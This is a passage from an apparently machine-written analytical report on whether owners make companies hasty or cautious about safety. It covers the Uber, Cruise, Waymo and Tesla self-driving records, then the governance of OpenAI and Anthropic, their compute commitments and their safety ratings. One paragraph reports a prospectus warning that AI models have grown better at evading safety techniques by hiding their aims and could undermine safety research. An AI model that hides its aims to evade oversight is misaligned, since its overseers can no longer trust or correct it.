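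None of the NTSB's 19 findings concerns Uber's investors. This is only weak evidence that investors played no part, because the board examined the car, the staff and the rules, and does not assign blame. If an investor had pressed for more miles, the investigators would have seen an operational decision to run more cars, which is what they found.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 miles an hour and a separate safety department. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars to prevent interference. Uber made this fix within nine months of the crash and could probably have made it earlier, so the original choice to turn the braking off looks more like hurry or neglect than a technical necessity. The reforms followed a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor and two reviews of the unit, while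 Uber was still private and had much the same investors as in March. It sold the unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

### The crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car then dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise, it pulled forward because its software mistook the collision for a side impact.

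The software caused the dragging, but the managers' dealings with regulators did as much to end the service. General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the firm reported that Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of the crash in meetings with officials. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that two California agencies suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere.

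Quinn Emanuel attributed the failings to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, all of which are faults of managers, according to Fortune (2024). The firm also said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators in the briefings the day after the crash, CBT News reports. News summaries of the report may be unreliable. Dan Luu, an engineer who compared it with five news stories about it, thought that four of the writers had probably not read it. The finding on deception also concerns only the briefings. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

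The law firm's account is weak evidence on whether General Motors had encouraged haste. Cruise paid for the investigation, and General Motors publicly blamed Cruise's leaders (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). Yet General Motors controlled Cruise and had announced the revenue target. It also had a large stake in Cruise's growth. Bloomberg's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024) notes that the crisis undercut its chief executive's plan to turn the car maker into a transportation company.

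Cruise's co-founders and nine other leaders left, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. It paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to a California regulator. The California regulator could have imposed $1.5 million, and Cruise had first offered it $75,000. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis, citing the time and money still needed and the growing competition. The loss of its permits had set Cruise back more than a year, while Waymo kept growing. As with the nuclear reactors, the owner stood to lose far more from an interruption to the business than from the legal penalties.

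### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo now operates in 15 American cities. It calculates that through June 2026 its driverless cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 185 actual crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with about 1,026 expected. Even if Waymo's estimate of the human rate were double the true rate, its cars' rate would still be 64 per cent lower.

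The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. In the data to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected, a reduction of 94 per cent, which means about three happened instead of 50. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent.

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. It also chose the human benchmark, which it has described as a rate for surface streets, so the comparison may be of little use for judging freeway driving. Outsiders can check the calculation because Waymo (2025) offers the data for download, but they cannot easily check the mileage.

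The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own assessment in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It sorted 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged that only 22 per cent were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Cruise had 50, but the institute could not calculate a rate for it because it had mileage only for Waymo. The institute independently concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often than people, but it relied on the company's own mileage figures.

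Waymo has faced scrutiny from regulators despite its low crash rate. In 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, and the school district asked it to stop running during pick-up and drop-off times. The district's letter listed 19 cases, according to Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office. CBT News, citing the district, reports that Waymo refused without explaining why. Waymo instead updated its software and filed a recall in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

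The update did not end the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and most of the incidents in that inquiry happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The NTSB is also investigating. Nobody has reported a collision in these cases, but Waymo declined to take the small precaution of pausing service near schools for a few hours a day. By the measure of risk tolerance used for the other companies, that counts against Waymo.

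Waymo's record on freeways is similarly mixed. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. In 2026 it restricted them after its cars had trouble with construction zones, and its internal safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA records that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. By November, three of its cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

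Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the regulator's order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars to correct how they handle closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its return to the freeways in June, nine days after the update began, now looks too quick.

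In 2026 Waymo also recalled cars that could drive into flooded roads. In January, one of its cars collided with a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation. More driving produces more such incidents even if the rate stays constant. At 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would have about 35 injury crashes in that time.

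### Tesla in late 2026

Tesla's record is harder to judge. It launched the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin in September 2026, and the cars had eight crashes in about two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles an hour. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in higher-speed tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The count means little without the mileage, because eight crashes would be a poor record over 100,000 miles but a fairly ordinary one over several million.

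Crash reports also mix very different events. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September case in Dallas in which a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. In October, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in school zones. The petitioner's evidence was three video clips, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

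Many more Teslas use the company's driver-assistance software, which requires a person to supervise. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report three more fatal crashes with such software in use in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, and question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Tesla advertises a much lower rate of major collisions than human drivers. The blogger Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Crashes that set off airbags while the software was in use rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times the number a year earlier.

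Motorhead attributes part of the rise to an increase in city driving, from 36 to 42 per cent of miles. But airbag crashes on highways also rose, by 160 per cent, so the increase in city driving can explain only some of it. Since these cars have drivers, the numbers measure how people and software perform together and are a poor guide to how Tesla's robotaxis perform.

| Programme | Crash record | Source of the crash counts | Source of the mileage |
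|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles | Waymo | Waymo |
| Waymo | 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles | Company reports, sorted by IIHS | Waymo |
| Cruise | 50 police-reportable crashes, no rate | Company reports, sorted by IIHS | None that IIHS could use |
| Tesla Cybercab | 8 crashes in two months, no rate | Tesla's reports, counted by Electrek | None |
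| Tesla driver assistance | 950 airbag crashes in nine months | Tesla | Tesla |

A ranking of owners by known incidents would partly reflect how much each company discloses, which puts more open companies at a disadvantage. Waymo publishes enough for critics to calculate its incident rates and dispute its benchmark, while a company that discloses less gives them less to work with.

### What four programmes can support

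Alphabet and General Motors were both publicly listed companies that kept control of their self-driving subsidiaries while bringing in outside investors. Alphabet waited eleven years to open a driverless service to the public. Managers at General Motors' subsidiary expanded quickly and did not tell regulators the worst fact about a crash. These two cases are enough to show that listed parents are neither consistently cautious nor consistently hasty.

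Corporate ownership may be too broad a category. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, whereas General Motors has no such shareholder, and Alphabet could afford a loss-making subsidiary far more easily. Waymo has also been less cautious in 2026 than it was in 2017, though Alphabet controlled it throughout. Outside investment and the evidence that the cars worked both grew over those years, and either could have sped up deployment.

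The age of each programme may also explain the differences. Uber's unit was three years old when its car killed someone, and Waymo was also still testing with people on board at that age. Later entrants could hire experienced engineers and buy better sensors, so Cruise's faster progress does not by itself prove haste. Its managers' silence about the dragging is better evidence of their attitude to risk.

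Technical differences may matter for Tesla, which relies on cameras. They explain less about Uber, Cruise and Waymo, which all combined cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Competition could have hurried any of the four companies, as the race model predicts for every kind of owner. Cruise and Waymo were competing for the same passengers in San Francisco.

State rules made a difference but do not explain the whole pattern. Uber had moved its cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. But Waymo tested in Arizona under the same loose rules without a comparable failure, and Cruise failed in California despite its permits. California's advantage was its power to take permits away, which it used against Cruise in 2023 and, in part, against Waymo in 2026. In both cases the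 company stopped the affected service in other states too.

The two failures also provide no evidence of risk-shifting, in which owners take risks with lenders' money. Neither investigation described the company as taking risks because it was in debt. Managers made the choices that investigators could document, such as halving the crew or staying silent in a meeting. Owners may have influenced these choices through targets and hiring, but showing that would require board minutes and internal messages, which neither Uber nor Cruise has published in full.

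With so few cases, a coincidence can easily look like a cause. For example, SoftBank invested in both Uber and Cruise, the two programmes with the worst failures. If two failures were distributed at random among four programmes, they would fall on that pair one time in six. The dates also make SoftBank an unlikely cause. It became a major investor in Uber in January 2018, months after Uber had cut its crews to one person, and it left Cruise a year and a half before the San Francisco crash.

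## What the charters and prospectuses of AI developers let owners do

Outsiders don't have board minutes, so they have to rely on legal documents. A company's charter sets out the rights that come with each kind of share. A prospectus, which a company has to publish before it sells shares to the public, explains those rights and the company's finances to investors. These documents show who could order an AI developer to slow down and who could overrule that order, but not whether anyone would use those powers.

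### OpenAI as a nonprofit with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. In 2019, needing far more money for computing power, it created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. For the earliest investors the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. With a cap that high, investors had nearly the usual incentive to favor growth, but they elected none of the directors, whose legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

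OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, as Gioino recounts in *Harvard Law* (2026). Investors also pressed for his return. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, according to Stokel-Walker.

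OpenAI's directors held the only votes and had undisputed legal control, but the company's value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave. Many employees also held a share in future profits, so they had money at stake as well as loyalty to Altman.

Whether nonprofit control failed as a safety measure depends on why the board dismissed Altman. Gioino writes that safety concerns reportedly played a part, but an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. If the review is right, the crisis tested whether a nonprofit board could remove a popular chief executive, which is different from delaying a release. Employees who would follow their boss to another company might still accept a three-month delay to a model they thought dangerous. The crisis is better evidence of how the board's power changed afterwards. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors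 "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left.

### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and holds 26 per cent of the shares. If a delayed release took $1 billion off the company's value, the Foundation would lose $260 million that it could have spent on charitable work. That gives the Foundation a financial reason to avoid delay, although its directors cannot keep the money themselves.

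OpenAI needed the consent of two attorneys general to restructure, because attorneys general supervise charities and OpenAI was a Delaware organisation with its headquarters in California. Both agreed not to object, on conditions. Under California's agreement, which Stokel-Walker describes, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

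Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be off the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

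Either OpenAI's management or its safety committee could therefore slow a release. Under the company's safety framework, an internal advisory group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The safety committee can stop an approved release. The committee belongs to the Foundation, whose board could presumably change the committee's members. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anyone who wanted to release a model the committee had stopped would have to persuade those directors, then explain the decision to two attorneys general.

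Legal scholars disagree about how this arrangement is likely to fail. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She worries that directors who serve on both boards will use their power too little, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Fried thinks the directors have too much power. Investors cannot remove them, so a future board could do as much damage as the one in 2023. He does not expect trouble soon because, he says, Altman chose the present board.

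Aprill's worry bears more directly on speed. If a safety committee never halts anything, the company moves as fast as its chief executive wants, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the committee saw no reason to act or was afraid to.

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Delaware's condition is that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, so the wording might matter in a dispute. Fried thinks the change is unimportant because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety.

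Private parties have had little success in enforcing the old mission. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its move away from being a nonprofit, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. OpenAI's June listing papers are confidential, so until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders cannot know whether new shareholders will get ordinary votes, or how much influence those votes would carry given the Foundation's right to choose the board. If investors object to the agreement, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen it.

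### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders designed its structure before outside investors had much say in it, whereas OpenAI had to work around its existing nonprofit. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains who holds them.

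| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the seven founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company that the founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, on a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as class A |
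| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who hold no stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders' share determines who fills the other three seats and the outcome of nearly every other shareholder vote. According to Anthropic's prospectus, people who buy shares on the stock market "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

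Anthropic's founders can keep control with an unusually small stake. Each owns about 240 million class A shares, or 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic also put 846.8 million class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company, but they hold just over half of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would reduce their share of the profits to about 2 per cent and leave their 50.1 per cent of the votes unchanged.

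The founders' gifts would weaken both their incentive to rush a release and their incentive to prevent a disaster. If a hasty release added $100 billion to Anthropic's value, the founders would together gain $10 billion today but only $2 billion after the gifts. If a disaster destroyed $100 billion, their loss would likewise fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. Their caution would then depend more on their convictions and reputations than on their money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also keeps voting rights over shares that belong to two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

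A majority of the founders decides how to cast the class F vote. If they cannot agree, the vote splits in the same proportions as the public's votes. The class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have been with the company for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires. Ordinary shareholders would then control general matters, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

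Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, exempts companies under a single controlling holder from some of its rules on independent directors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board. The trust is meant to act as a check on the company, but its control also releases the company from a standard safeguard for investors, though most of Anthropic's directors may be independent anyway.

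### A dispute over a release

The trustees could not normally forbid Amodei to release a model they thought too dangerous. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer even to the board. Under the company's safety policy, Amodei and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

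*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes one exception. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if management wants to go ahead largely on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. This requirement comes from the safety policy, which the company can revise more easily than its charter. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, goes further and describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

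In other cases the trustees would have to work through the directors. They could ask the four directors they elect to vote for a delay, and replace any who refused. Four votes out of seven would ordinarily be enough to instruct or dismiss the chief executive.

One of those four seats is less secure than the rest. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that when the trust names a particular "designated" director, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the question to a vote of employees. The trust and the founders can each be sure of three seats, so in a bitter dispute the employees might choose the director with the deciding vote. Gioino also notes that some board decisions need more than a simple majority. If a halt were among them, four votes would not be enough.

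In October one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three directors on each side. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie, according to loops. If the new charter kept that rule, an empty trust seat would let the chief executive cast the deciding vote on their own decision when the trustees wanted to reverse it.

### Changing or removing the trust

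*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's lawyers published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to amend the trust and so change its powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust alone, which the lawyers called a kind of failsafe.

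Critics saw the failsafe as the weak point. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company published the trust agreement, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If investors could abolish the trust whenever it cost them money, the trustees could influence only decisions that mattered little to investors, and a slowdown at a leading AI developer would matter to them.

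Fried defends the failsafe with the example of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission, and whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven American states sold Unilever shares from their pension funds, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights, and it later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, conclude that guardians whom nobody can remove may hurt both investors and their own cause, while trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will push in their preferred direction but stop short of a fight.

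The analogy has limits. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales in one place, and Unilever could reverse that a year later with little harm to anyone but the licensee's critics. If trustees delayed a dangerous model and investors then forced its release, the harm could be irreversible. Moderation is also less valuable in AI trustees, because trustees who back down when the stakes are highest give the least protection when the trust's founders expected to need it most.

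Fried and Reiter made their argument before the founders received their special share, which changes who can use the failsafe. Outside investors now have at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so if the founders' share counts towards the majority needed to use the failsafe, investors who disliked a slowdown could not reach that majority without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders who wanted to go faster than the trustees would then need only their employees' support.

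Anthropic's employees are in a position similar to the one OpenAI's staff improvised in 2023, but they have a formal vote. Rijo reports that their class E shares give no right to profits and are lost if the holder joins a rival. Most employees probably also own stock or options that would lose value in a long delay. But people who joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety may be more willing than outside shareholders to accept a delay. The documents don't show how employees would vote.

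Anthropic defends the trust by arguing that trustees with no money in the company can weigh the public's interests fairly. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company says it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit properly when its decisions have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". When it announced the appointment of former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

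The trustees choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor investors can appoint new trustees directly. But the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Mowshowitz objects that the trustees' expertise makes the trust look much more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Alongside Bernanke, the trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They may be good at noticing a dishonest chief executive, but to overrule the company's engineers on whether a model is dangerous, they would need technical advisers whom they trusted more than the engineers. Kahn (2026), in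 *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure.

Shareholders who thought the trustees or the company had broken the rules would also find it hard to sue. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep holding them throughout the case. Before the listing, press reports put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion or more. Even if only half of that were in shares that count towards the threshold, a group would need about $75 billion of stock. Amazon and Google might be large enough investors, but they hold mainly non-voting shares. The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the agreement separately, so the public depends on one of them being willing to sue the others.

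The company's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors who delay a deployment. Shareholders who lost money from the delay would struggle to win a lawsuit, because the directors could cite the public purpose they must also serve.

### Founders at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Other large developers have no equivalent of the trust or the Foundation. Mark Zuckerberg holds extra votes at Meta, as The Next Web notes in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Anthropic's founders sought extra votes for the usual reason, to insulate themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

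Founders with this much control can ignore a falling share price for years, which should ease the pressure that Stein described. But they can also ignore shareholders who want more caution. In 2024, investors at Alphabet and Meta proposed that each company report on the risk that its generative AI would spread false information. Both proposals failed, with less than a fifth of the votes.

Totals like these understate support among investors other than the founder. Suppose that a founder with 60 per cent of the votes opposes a proposal, and it gets 18 per cent overall. The other shareholders hold 40 per cent of the votes, so 45 per cent of their votes went in favour. The proposal would have lost even if all of them had supported it. Such votes can embarrass a founder and show managers what large funds think, but they cannot force a slowdown.

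A proposal of this sort would do no better at Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes and the public 49.9. But Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its directors, whereas the founders of Alphabet and Meta choose the whole board. A founder at any of these companies could slow deployment without fearing dismissal by shareholders. Musk could order xAI to delay a model, and no investor could stop him.

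Investors have accepted founder control and given founders little reason to share power. Lichtenberg reports that 41 per cent of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may explain only part of this difference, because the most sought-after companies can demand it.

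The table leaves out regulators and courts, which could order a halt at any of the five.

| Developer | Who could order a slowdown | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive; the Foundation's safety committee; the Foundation, by replacing directors | The Foundation's board, if the committee ordered it; employees, by threatening to leave |
| Anthropic | The chief executive; the board; the trust, through the directors it elects | The founders and employees, if the trust ordered it |
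| Alphabet | Managers and directors, with the founders' tolerance | The founders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | No shareholder |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | No shareholder |

### Promises to buy computing power

Contracts can limit owners as firmly as any charter. In an amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the payments run over roughly two decades. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate, covering the commitments would take all of its revenue for a little over 13 years.

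Spread evenly over 20 years, the bill would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay that comfortably if revenue keeps growing as it has, but not if revenue stalls. Much like interest on a debt, the payments are due whether or not the company releases a new model. A slowdown that stops revenue from growing therefore makes every later payment harder to meet, no matter who controls the board.

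Sharma suggests that boards test this by modelling a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The published figures allow a rough version for Anthropic, whose revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delay had prevented all of that growth while costs stayed the same, the third-quarter operating loss would have been about $6 billion instead of $567 million. Losing all the growth is a harsh assumption, because existing models would have kept attracting customers. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the listing, enough to cover more than 20 losses of that size.

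The company could therefore afford the revenue lost in one pause. However, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1 per cent fall in its share price costs shareholders $15 billion, nearly three times that revenue. The founders could absorb that loss, but it would matter to employees who own shares, and the trust's power depends partly on those employees.

The type of contract a company has for computing power affects how much a pause costs. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. If a year's capacity costs $100 million under a long contract and $150 million rented quarter by quarter, a company that pauses for one quarter pays $112.5 million for short rentals, still more than the long contract. Short rentals are the better choice only if the company expects to pause for more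 than a third of the time. A company that expects few pauses will therefore sensibly sign long contracts, after which pausing saves it nothing.

A developer that delays a model can run safety tests on the chips it would have used to serve customers, which lowers the real cost of testing. But the tests bring in no money for the next payment.

Some suppliers are also investors, and their contracts give them leverage that their shares do not. Rijo reports, from contracts filed with the prospectus, that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a short delay would cause it to miss one. Amazon's funding depends on the delivery of computing capacity. Neither company can use its non-voting shares to elect a director, but Google could withhold money if a slowdown caused Anthropic to miss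 a target.

Broadcom, which supplies chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (a form of loan) in place of cash rent. The notes carry interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent during a "breach period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.09 billion after a year at the lower rate and $1.14 billion at the higher one. In the short run, this helps a company that wants to slow down, because it doesn't need cash for the rent. Later, the company has more debt, which makes Jensen and Meckling's argument about owners who gamble with lenders' money more relevant.

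OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta have also been buying enormous amounts of computing power, so Anthropic is not alone in facing this pressure. Alphabet and Meta can pay for it from their large advertising businesses, which would keep earning money if an AI model came out six months late. A company that sells little except AI models has little other income to cover its costs during a delay.

### Safety and profit in Anthropic's prospectus

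Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use. It doesn't commit to a particular amount of safety spending or a fixed waiting period. Management decides case by case, so it can be more or less cautious than a rule would require.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells. Its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have become better at evading some safety techniques by hiding their aims, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". These admissions are unusually frank, though lawyers also put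 warnings in a prospectus to protect a company from investors who might sue.

Anthropic adds that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. This is Shavell's problem on the largest scale, since even a company with $131 billion in cash could pay for only part of a disaster that did trillions of dollars in harm.

The clearest case of Anthropic giving up business on principle is its refusal to agree that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, a condition that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company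 has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warns investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and drive customers away whatever the outcome. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders would accept a loss to keep a stated limit when they answered to private investors. It is weaker evidence about speed, since a company can refuse some customers and still release models as fast as it can.

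Mowshowitz finds the prospectus much less reassuring on speed. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal business. The company's commercial plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. The amended prospectus adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Rijo explains that meeting this definition would trigger additional safety rules, so the plan that investors are funding would also place more restrictions on the company.

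Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative, but it wants any broader restraint to apply to the whole industry. Gan's model gives that position some support, because when one laboratory in the model slows down, its rivals slow down by less. The position also means that the trustees, who have authority only over Anthropic's board, could be asked to approve a pace that everyone at the company considers too fast.

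## Safety ratings and release decisions compared across AI developers

Charters show who could slow an AI developer down, but not how careful the developer has been. Some evidence of how careful developers have been comes from organisations that rate their safety practices and from the developers' own policies and releases. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so any comparison by type of owner rests on very few cases.

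### How two organisations rate developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers. It also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

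SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scores companies only on what they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checks the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs itself. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

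A company can therefore score points for a promise it breaks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although the company had promised in its policy to share such results.

The table lists both ratings alongside each company's owners as of June 2026. A dash means the company had published no safety policy for SaferAI to score.

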